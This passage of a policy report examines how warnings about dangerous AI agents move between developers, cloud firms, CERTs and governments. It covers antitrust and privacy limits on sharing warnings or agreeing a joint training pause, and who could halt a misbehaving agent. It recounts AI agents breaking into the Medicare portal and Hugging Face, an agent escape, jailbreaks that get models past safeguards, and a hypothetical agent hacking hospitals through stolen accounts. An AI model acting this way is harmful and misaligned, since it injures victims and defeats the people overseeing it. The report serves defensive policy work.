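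CISA may lack the staff and influence to lead any of this. One industry source quoted in Axios's *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said the agency was "at the table, not in the game" on AI security. Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that by November CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force. The task force was discussing how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Companies could end up having to warn two federal offices, with no clear rule about which to warn first.

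### Warnings across borders

AIS has foreign participants, but national CERTs usually warn each other directly. Many belong to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which was founded in 1990 and has hundreds of member teams worldwide. FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, so teams in Brazil and Japan understand Amber to mean the same thing. It also gives members each other's contact details. OpenAI reported its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal to a general public inbox, a mistake that a good list of emergency contacts helps to prevent.

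Suppose an AI agent running in a Singapore data center breaks into a hospital in Brazil. The hospital tells Brazil's national CERT, which finds the owner of the attacking network address and writes to its counterpart in Singapore. The Singaporean team contacts the cloud provider, which decides whether to suspend the customer. Teams that often work together may have bilateral agreements or personal contacts, which can shorten the exchange between them to a phone call. But the warning still passes through four organisations, and any of them may ask for more evidence or be closed for the night.

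Most national CERTs can only advise the companies they contact. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, publishes warnings and helps victims but does not regulate companies. CISA has more power over the US government's networks. In December 2020, after Russian hackers tampered with SolarWinds' Orion software, it ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the product or power it down. In a more routine case, it gave agencies three days to deal with four flaws that attackers were already using (Trent, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, November 21, 2026).

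CISA could probably use the same power to make federal agencies stop using a dangerous AI model. Wiley notes that CISA's directives generally do not apply to private organisations, so the developer could keep running the model for everyone else. The advice that CISA and the NSA published in October 2026 on keeping models inside their test environments was voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

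India's national team, CERT-In, is an exception because it can legally give directions to companies and data centers. It also requires them to report many kinds of incident within six hours. The team might be able to order a data center in Mumbai to act against a dangerous agent running there, but if the agent were running in Virginia, CERT-In would have to send a warning and hope that somebody there acted on it.

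## Antitrust and confidentiality law: the 2015 information-sharing act applied to a pause signal

A company that wants to warn a competitor about a dangerous AI model usually has to ask its lawyers first. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on and, to a lesser extent, what they may tell each other. Confidentiality rules in contracts, privacy statutes and secrecy laws limit whose information a company may pass on.

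In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes most of these obstacles for warnings about computer attacks. It clearly covers a stolen credential and clearly does not cover a proposal that two developers jointly stop training, but many pause signals fall between these cases. The act was in force on December 5, 2026, but was due to expire on December 11.

### What the 2015 act protects

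The act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system. This includes information about suspicious scanning, software flaws, ways of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident has caused. The act defines a threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to damage a system's security or the data on it. The definition does not require a human attacker, so a break-in by an AI agent should count.

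The 2015 act lets a company share an indicator for a cybersecurity purpose even if another law would forbid it. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the act's rules. The liability protections also cover antitrust law, whether a company shares with the government or with another company (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A company that warns the federal government normally has to use an approved channel, such as Automated Indicator Sharing, to get the liability protections. Sharing is voluntary, and the act creates no duty to act on a warning.

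The act requires senders to remove unrelated personal data, as they do for Automated Indicator Sharing. Its antitrust exemption does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or information about "future competitive planning". A developer's plan to stop training its next model would probably fall into that last category.

Congress originally gave the act a ten-year term, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress has since extended it for short periods, sometimes letting it lapse in between. A stopgap funding bill moved the latest expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing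 law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure on social media companies.

The act protects only indicators sent before it expires, and that protection lasts after expiry. An automatic feed between companies would therefore have to stop on the expiry date or continue without protection.

### Four messages to a competitor

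Suppose one developer wants to send another each of these messages.

| Message | Does the 2015 act cover it? | What applies if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Attackers have stolen this account and are using it from this address" | Yes | If the act lapses, ordinary antitrust and privacy law, and contracts |
| "This wording gets a model past its safeguards" | Perhaps, if the result threatens a computer system | Antitrust law, which usually looks at the effects of the exchange |
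| "Our unreleased model can break into a company's network without help" | Probably not | The same, plus trade-secret rules if the details belong to someone else |
| "We are halting training. Will you?" | No | Antitrust law on agreements and invitations to collude |

The stolen account is easy to share. Its name may identify a real person, but the sender can leave it in because it is directly related to the threat. Even if the act lapsed, the antitrust risk would be small. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, jointly stated that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The sender would mainly lose the act's protection against privacy claims and other lawsuits.

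A jailbreak defeats a control, but the act is about controls that protect computer systems and their data. Amazon could argue that the act covered a warning about its jailbreak of Fable 5, because that jailbreak made the model look for flaws in code. The argument is harder to make for a jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a pathogen, which threatens people instead of computers. The act also excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, and some jailbreaks may do no more than that.

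Experts disagree about how much the act covers. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. He still wanted Congress to add new ones, for example for distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* concludes that the act does not cover the current set of AI risks. Given this disagreement, a cautious company lawyer may hesitate to approve a message. However, ordinary antitrust law would rarely forbid sending a competitor a jailbreak, because it contains no information about prices or output.

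It is harder to tell whether the act covers the test result, because the result describes what a model could do, while the act is about actions against computer systems. If the test exposed a flaw in somebody's software, the act would cover sharing the flaw, but probably not the fact that the model found it unaided. A competitor who receives the message also learns how advanced a coming product is. The sender can reduce the antitrust risk by leaving out the launch date, price and customers, and by sending the result only to the recipient's safety staff.

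A developer that tells a competitor it is halting training takes a much greater legal risk if it also asks the competitor to halt. If the competitor agrees, the two may have made an illegal agreement. Even if it refuses, the developer may face legal trouble, because the FTC has treated an invitation to collude as unfair competition even when nobody accepted it. The developer could more safely tell a government agency why it stopped, and the agency could then ask other developers about the same danger.

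### The case against a joint pause, premise by premise

For information about safety alone, US courts would normally apply the "rule of reason", which means weighing an arrangement's harm to competition against its benefits. An agreement to halt may get harsher treatment. The argument that it is illegal has six premises:

1. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.
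2. Frontier developers compete with each other.
3. If they settle on a common halt, they have made an agreement, even if nobody writes it down.
4. The halt reduces output, because customers get fewer models or get them later.
5. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to reduce output as illegal in itself ("per se"), without weighing its effects.
6. Even a court that did weigh the effects would not accept safety as a reason for competing less.

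OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete, but it may be hard to prove that they have agreed on anything. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly said they agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies made an illegal deal that would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

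*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff from several developers acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. A court may find that executives who praised an essay on the same day had not committed themselves to anything. Still, the lawsuit shows that a developer can be sued without having signed an agreement or drawn a federal agency's interest.

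The fourth premise treats training as output, but training is research, and a company may never sell the resulting model. US enforcers have challenged agreements to slow research before. In 1969, the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the question. An agreement to keep a finished model off the market looks more like an ordinary cartel.

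Just Security gives an example of such an agreement, in which developers slow foreign copying by at first releasing their best models only to trusted partners. If one developer did this alone, copiers could use a competitor's comparable model. The developers would therefore have to act together, but then their plan could look like a joint restriction of output and be illegal per se. The same problem would arise if several companies wanted to give the government more than the voluntary 30 days to test a model before release, since any company that waited alone could fall behind.

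The per se rule may not apply. Courts generally reserve it for familiar kinds of agreement that almost always harm consumers, and a temporary halt to deal with a dangerous AI model is unfamiliar. A judge might therefore weigh the halt's effects, especially if it were short and tied to a particular flaw.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this case might prevent agencies and courts from weighing AI safety against harm to competition.

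The developers could instead argue that a pause helps competition. Customers cannot easily check whether a model is safe, so they might buy more AI services if developers jointly repaired a flaw before resuming sales. This argument suits a two-week halt for repairs better than an indefinite halt to all frontier training.

Much of the caution about sharing information comes from the penalties for antitrust violations. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years for criminal violations of the Sherman Act, and successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

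### Article 101 in Europe

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production, technical development or investment. It could clearly apply to an agreement to pause training. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on technology that cleaned diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers who agreed to pause would be trying to reduce harm, but they too would be agreeing to limit technical development.

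Staying silent can be riskier in Europe. In a 2016 case, Lithuanian travel agencies had been sent a message through a shared booking system announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume an agency had taken part in the coordination if it knew of the message and did not distance itself from it. A developer that received "We are halting training. Will you?" might need to object openly or report the message, even if it never replied.

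An American exemption would not bind the European Commission. Article 101 allows an exception for an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause by all the leading developers might not meet the last condition. Companies have to decide for themselves whether they qualify, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. The title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the official in charge would need persuading.

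### Withdrawn guidelines and a proposed exemption

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines did not mention AI, but lawyers could use them to predict how enforcers would treat a joint project. The guidelines would not have cleared an industry-wide pause, because their safe zone for joint research required at least three independent research efforts outside the group, and a pause is meant to leave no comparable project running.

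The Justice Department and the FTC have asked for comments on replacement guidelines but do not appear to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation. A company can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan, or an advisory opinion from the FTC, but either can take months. Companies can reduce the damages they risk by registering a joint research venture, but Just Security notes that urgent contacts between researchers rarely involve such a formal arrangement.

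On July 23, 2026, U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies exchange information about listed AI security risks without violating antitrust law. The list includes help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, contain it or switch it off. Because the bill covers the potential for such harm, it would probably protect the third message in the table, the test result.

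The bill would also protect agreements to delay training or release, so it could cover the fourth message. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before the delay began, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. For an automatic pause, they could prepare most of the notice in advance and send it within seconds. The bill does not make clear whether one standing notice could cover several later pauses.

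A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. This could be hard for a developer that has fallen behind and stands to gain from a pause. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The Justice Department might argue, for example, that a pause would let Chinese developers take the lead.

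The July bill explicitly names agreements, while an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, focused on protecting the exchange of information to coordinate a delay. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. No such exemption had become law by December 5.

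The Trump administration has been wary of AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, stating what he said was a personal opinion, warned that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations could protect the largest companies from new competitors. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

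### Whether companies exaggerate the risk

There is some evidence that antitrust law stops AI developers from talking to each other. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified in June that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Employees of leading developers have also said privately that company lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason the companies do not cooperate more. The Just Security article comes from people who helped develop the proposed exemption, so they have an interest in showing that companies need it. The bill's sponsors likewise argue in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Capitol Releases, 2026) that AI developers have no legal framework comparable to the one for cyber threats.

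Others think the companies have more freedom than they admit. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that they already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

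The antitrust risk of sharing technical facts is probably overstated. Forum members have exchanged jailbreaks under their agreement, and the September lawsuit is about an alleged slowdown. Antitrust law explains even less of companies' silence towards victims and suppliers, which are not usually competitors. OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face about the misused credentials in May with little antitrust risk. Companies do have good reason to be nervous about a joint halt.

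Developers may not need an agreement, though. Each could publish its own conditions for a pause and follow them regardless of what its competitors did. If an agent's escape met several companies' conditions, those companies would all pause without having agreed to. They should still keep records showing that each made its own decision, since the September plaintiffs treated public statements as evidence of a deal. A government could also order a pause, as the United States effectively did with Anthropic's two models in June. Antitrust law generally lets companies ask for such an order, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies seeking regulation.

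### Confidentiality rules and their emergency exceptions

A warning that complies with antitrust law may still contain information that the sender has promised or is required to keep secret.

Contracts with business customers often require an AI developer or cloud provider to protect the customer's data. Many of these contracts allow disclosures required by law, and some also allow disclosures to prevent harm. The 2015 act bars lawsuits over properly shared indicators but leaves existing contracts in force, so a customer could argue that its contract still forbids the disclosure. Developers could avoid this dispute by adding a clause to new contracts that lets them share account names, network addresses and commands used in an attack.

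The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally prevents companies that store or carry the public's messages from disclosing their contents. In an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury, a company may give the contents to a government, but this exception does not cover disclosure to another developer or the victim. A company may generally give account records to another company, but it needs an exception to volunteer them to a government.

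How the 1986 law applies to chatbot conversations is unsettled. If it applies, a developer could show the FBI a customer's prompts about attacking a hospital when patients' lives were at risk, but might not be able to show them to the hospital. If the agent were only emptying bank accounts, the emergency exception would not apply. The developer could still share the relevant commands as indicators under the 2015 act while it remained in force.

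In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to any information about an identifiable person, which can include a username or network address. It recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, if the company uses no more than it needs, and permits processing to protect someone's life. Sending data outside the EU requires a further legal basis. A European hosting company could probably send an American developer the address and account name an agent had used, but would find it harder to justify sending a complete transcript full of bystanders' names.

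Trade-secret law lets a developer reveal its own secrets, but the developer may lose legal protection for them if it does not require the recipient to keep them confidential. Sharing a customer's or supplier's secrets is a greater problem, because US law has no general emergency exception that lets a company give another firm's secrets to a competitor. US law protects individuals who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government or a lawyer. EU law has a broader exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, but an AI accident may not involve wrongdoing. The Frontier Model Forum designed its sharing system partly to protect members' intellectual property.

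Legal privilege can make a company slower to share information just after it discovers an incident. Lawyers often direct the investigation so that opponents in a later lawsuit cannot demand the resulting advice and reports. If the company shows a report to outsiders, it may lose that protection. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, partly because the bank had used it for ordinary business purposes and shared it widely.

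Privilege has no emergency exception, but the company can waive it. Privilege also does not cover facts such as network addresses, so the company can share those without sharing its lawyers' advice. A second team could collect addresses, account names and times for immediate release while the lawyers worked on their report. Under the 2015 act, sharing indicators with the federal government does not waive privilege, but the act has no such provision for sharing with a competitor.

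Only a government can clear a company's staff to see classified intelligence. In an emergency, however, the US classification order allows an agency head or their designee to disclose classified information to people without clearance when this is necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. The information stays classified, so a developer might be able to act on it without being free to explain why. An agency can often avoid the problem by removing the source and sending only the account name or address the developer needs.

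### What safe harbours can solve

A safe harbour is a legal promise that information shared in good faith won't be used to punish whoever shared it. The 2015 act provides one, and the July bill would create another that covers only antitrust claims. The White House's November advice on incident reports offers weaker protection because it does not bind courts.

A well-designed safe harbour would mainly save time. If a developer's lawyers could approve a whole category of warning in advance, an engineer or program could send each one without another legal review. The clarity of the rules may matter as much as how much they permit. Just Security suggests that the 2015 act may not have greatly changed what antitrust law allowed, but that it made companies far more certain about what they could share.

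Legal protection does not give a company a reason to send a warning. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in information sharing while the 2015 act's future was uncertain, although the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. A frontier developer would still gain little by reporting that its own agent had escaped, and a safe harbour would not stop customers from leaving over the news.

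A safe harbour for sharing a warning would also normally leave the company liable for the incident itself. If OpenAI had promptly reported its agents' attack in July, Hugging Face could still have sought compensation for the damage. Removing that liability might lead companies to report more incidents, but it would give them less reason to be careful.

Nor can a legal promise help with evidence that nobody has read, such as the Hugging Face credentials in OpenAI's own records in July.

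## Whether any party could see enough to act across borders

After a company reads its evidence and its lawyers approve a warning, the warning still has to reach somebody in the right country. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal was a simple cross-border case, with one American developer and one Australian agency, but news of it took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

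An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the portal early on June 19, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. Staff there checked the inbox once a day and began work on the email a day and a half after it arrived. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

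Detection therefore took up to 54 days. Attribution took almost no time, because OpenAI was reading its own agent's records. Sharing took 38 days: OpenAI took 29 to send an email, and Australian officials took another nine to pass the news upward. The email offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian. A prompt email would have saved a month, but the government would still have been unprepared for the warning.

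After the case, Singapore's security minister, K. Shanmugam, and other countries' representatives asked AI companies to tell them about incidents "in real time", according to *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026). Shanmugam attended a roundtable with American and Chinese officials and with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. He said the companies were generally cooperative but called the matter "a work in progress".

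### What each party can see and stop

The delays in this table come from the cases and laws described so far, except for Chile's three-hour deadline, which appears in the example below.

| Party | Signals it holds | Typical delay | Whom it may tell | What it can stop | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, model output, test logs | Seconds with live monitoring; up to 8 months if nobody reads the logs | Victims, competitors and governments, within contracts and privacy law | Its own service and test runs | Wherever it serves customers from its own machines |
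| Cloud provider | Accounts, bills, traffic | Minutes, once it knows what to look for | Mainly governments; others for traces of an attack | An account or a machine | Its own data centers |
| Chip maker | Sales, some chip locations | Minutes with a ping; otherwise until the next audit | Buyers and governments | New orders and support | Wherever it sells, but not chips already installed |
| Security firm | Activity on customers' machines | Seconds to days | Customers, other firms, the public | Programs on those machines | Wherever it has customers |
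| Victim | Logs of its own machines | 2 to 5 days at Hugging Face; Services Australia learned from OpenAI | Almost anyone, if it removes personal data | Access to its own network | Its own sites |
| US government | Intelligence, test results, companies' reports | About a day in June 2026 | Companies and allies, unless the evidence is classified | American companies' models and exports | Worldwide, if an American company runs the model |
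| Other governments | Intelligence, reports from local companies | 3 hours in Chile to 15 days in the EU for a first report | Each other, often through CERTs | Companies under their jurisdiction | Their own territory or market |

Victims and security firms are well placed to see harm, but they can act only on their own or their customers' machines. Developers and the US government can stop a model in many countries at once, but they may hear about the harm late.

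### An attack through four countries

Suppose an American developer licenses its model to two cloud companies, one German and one Japanese, which run it on their own machines for their own customers. Someone steals a customer account at each company and uses both accounts to direct an AI agent to hack hospitals in Chile.

The German company has the first evidence. One of its customers, an engineering firm, suddenly starts using the model all night. The company's classifiers classify the requests as ordinary network testing, because the attacker has divided the work into harmless-looking tasks, as the Chinese group did with Claude in 2025. The company could close the account within minutes but has no reason to. The Japanese company sees much the same and does not know about the German account. The developer may see only the total usage by each cloud company's customers.

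Six hours later, staff at one of the hospitals cannot open patients' records. They find connections in the hospital's logs from an address in Germany and another in Japan. The hospital blocks both, but the agent has other targets. Chile's cybersecurity law requires operators of essential services to send the national response team a first alert within three hours. When several hospitals report the same two addresses, the Chilean team becomes the first party to see that the incidents are part of one attack, but it has no authority over either cloud company.

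The Chilean team writes to its counterparts in Germany and Japan. The German account closes seven hours later. In Japan it is a public holiday, and the account stays open for 24 hours. The agent keeps working from Japan, so the quick German response doesn't end the attack:

6 hours to detect + 3 hours to alert + the longer of 7 and 24 hours = 33 hours

These times are invented, but any attack that runs through several countries at once would last until the slowest country responded.

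The agent could also keep stealing accounts. If it takes over a new one every 12 hours and each lasts 33 hours, it will have an average of 33 ÷ 12 = 2.75 accounts running at any time. Even if the cloud companies closed every account they heard about, the agent would still have others running. They would need to close each account within 12 hours of its theft to bring the average down to one.

It would be better to stop the agent from using the model. The German company can warn the model's developer, because its records show which model the stolen account was using. The developer could then write a classifier that recognises the attack and send it to both cloud companies, or ask them to withdraw the model. Whether the developer could require them to do either would depend on its contracts. The developer would also need to see some of the agent's commands, which the German company could share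 more easily than complete conversations. The US government could order the developer to act, but nobody has told US officials about the attack yet.

### The same attack with an open model

Suppose the developer has released the model's weights, and the attacker runs copies on private computers in Germany and Japan. The hospitals see the same connections and the Chilean team sends the same warnings. This time the addresses lead to internet providers, which know the subscribers' names and can cut off their connections. No company has records of the prompts, computing bills or classifier alerts. Until the police seize the computers, investigators may not know which model the attacker used, or even that an AI was involved. The attacker can also copy the weights to another computer and continue the attack.

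A halt would be harder still if the computers belonged to other victims. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that freely available models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one machine to the next. Their worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, considered this more concerning than OpenAI's July breach. Each infected machine's address would lead to an office or clinic that had done nothing wrong, and stopping the worm would mean cleaning every machine. A security firm that could recognise the worm might have the best chance, because it could block it on all its customers' machines with one update.

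Matias and Zhang want incident reporting for open models to cover the whole supply chain, so companies that build agents from these models or sell products containing them would also have to report failures. This could reveal accidents at legitimate businesses, but an attacker using a private copy of the weights and homemade tools would have no supplier to report the attack.

### Who could order a halt

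The US government has the widest legal reach because most leading developers, the largest cloud companies and Nvidia are American. The June order took two models offline worldwide within hours. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant can also demand data that a US provider stores abroad. But the government could not directly order the German and Japanese cloud companies to close the stolen accounts, and in the open-model case it would have no service to shut down. It also depends on others for evidence, as it did on Amazon in June.

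Other countries have reason to distrust an American halt. In June, hospitals or banks abroad could have lost a tool they relied on because of evidence the United States did not publish. Hersman, who wants the government and AI companies to cooperate more closely, described Washington's use of its controls as "seemingly punitive and arbitrary". Governments that fear another such order may encourage local companies to use domestic or open models, which would reduce how much of the AI they use Washington could shut off.

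A global cloud company can suspend an account in another country without a treaty. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, about seven weeks after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft relied on its own business records, including data on the customer's storage use in the Netherlands, and did not read the customer's content.

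The same power makes customers nervous. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the EU had imposed sanctions on it. India does not recognise such sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A cloud company also has no control over its competitors' machines, so even the largest could close only one of the two accounts in the example.

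A developer is best placed to act across borders when its model runs only on its own machines. It can connect attacks in different countries, as Anthropic did in the 2025 espionage campaign, and withdraw the model everywhere without asking a foreign government. But it first has to notice the problem, which the Medicare breach suggests could take weeks, and then be willing to lose revenue and anger its customers. A halt by a private company may raise less suspicion abroad than one by a foreign government, but a hospital that depends on the model would have just as little say in the decision.

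The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has some of the clearest powers over models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model across the EU's 27-country market. Such an order could also affect users elsewhere if the developer could not separate them from European users, as Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in June.

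These powers suit an investigation better than an emergency. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the July attack. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry. An order against an American model could easily start a trade dispute, since the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over EU penalties on American technology companies.

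China's authorities could probably act quickly within China. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious network incidents within an hour, and other network operators within four. The Cyberspace Administration of China can suspend a generative AI service that breaks its rules and have foreign ones blocked. If a Chinese company's chatbot were causing harm from servers in China, the government would have the evidence and the power to stop it.

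But many of the best Chinese models are openly available, and copies outside China would keep running. Chinese authorities would also have trouble persuading other countries to act. If they asked Washington to halt an American model, officials there might suspect China of trying to give its developers time to catch up. Chinese officials would have the same suspicion about an American request.

The international network of government AI institutes has experts who could judge a technical warning. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*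 (2026) lists members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The network's first joint guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, get a model to show its full abilities, and make test results comparable. This could speed up a decision in an emergency, because the Japanese institute might accept an American test result without repeating the test. But the network works on the science of evaluation and does not appear to have a role in emergencies or the power to halt a model. China and Chile are not members, so in the example, the country with the clearest view of the attack would be outside the network.

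### Proposals to bring the evidence together

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where American officials and company staff with security clearances would combine classified intelligence with companies' data. Companies would supply patterns of suspicious activity, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about their models' abilities. Firewalls would prevent the government from using this data for regulatory or criminal action against the companies. The center would speed up sharing, and probably decisions too, because the people involved would have worked together before an emergency. It would help less with attribution, because Hersman would exclude logs that identify users, which could include the name of a stolen account.

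Hersman warns that a developer can face criminal liability for passing on export-controlled findings, for example about weapons, so it may be safer for the company to say nothing. With a clear mandate, the center could ease this problem by establishing who may receive such findings.

The American center would have limited reach across borders. Hersman expects the company staff with clearances to be few and all US citizens, and thinks a fully joint center with other countries would take too long to negotiate. She would instead connect the American center to existing networks, possibly including the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The Chilean team might at best receive a summary with the secrets removed. Hersman would start with biological threats, because she considers the existing channels for cyber threats better developed.

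*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes giving a similar job to an existing body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office would become the "federal fusion point" for AI risks, combining intelligence with what CAISI learns from companies and passing warnings to CISA and other agencies. This would speed up sharing within the US government, where a warning could otherwise get stuck as it did in Canberra. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the director already has a role in the White House's AI task force, including deciding whether companies may set up a self-regulatory body.

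Rosen and Covino also want the government to decide in advance how it will respond to particular warning signs, which would reduce the time it needs to decide when one appears. An automatic pause would also be a response decided in advance, but the responses they suggest are stricter export controls and more investment in automated defenses.

Rosen and Covino also propose an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange", which fits the Chilean attack better. It would bring together major developers and cloud providers to detect and disrupt attacking agents. If the developer and both cloud companies belonged to it, they could compare the two stolen accounts directly, which would speed up attribution and sharing. However, Rosen and Covino want the US intelligence office to help set it up, which might make German or Japanese companies hesitate to send it customer data.

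Making agents traceable would probably save the most time on attribution. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, and Rosen and Covino want identifiers for agents used by federal agencies. A developer could, for example, give each agent a signed number to present whenever it connected to another organisation's system. A victim could send the number to the developer, which would look up the account. If OpenAI's agents had left such numbers at Hugging Face in July, the two companies might have found the source in minutes instead of five to seven days.

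Identifiers could also shorten the halt. Rosen and Covino want standards for revoking them, so that other systems could refuse an agent whose identifier was no longer valid. But an agent that breaks in through a software flaw does not have to present an identifier. An agent on a stolen account might carry the real customer's identifier, which would at least show the cloud provider which account to close. An attacker with an open model could omit the identifier, and if websites refused all agents without one, the agent could pretend to be a person.

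Singapore has proposed an international pilot to collect reports of AI failures. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong presented it on October 28, 2026, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. Wong compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to record, then look for secure ways to exchange it. Governments and businesses that use AI would contribute, because most of what is now known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers.

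The pilot would mainly speed up sharing between countries, and common categories could help governments decide faster. It would work better for sharing lessons from past incidents than for live warnings, and would not by itself provide the real-time notice that Shanmugam requested two weeks earlier. Participation would be voluntary. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that Finland and Norway promised further talks between experts but gave no timetable, and did not say that other countries had accepted the pilot.

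A separate proposal would create an international incident-response center, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. If such a center had staff on duty at all hours, the Chilean team could ask it to find somebody in Japan during the holiday. The data would be shared faster, but the Japanese company would still decide whether to close the account.

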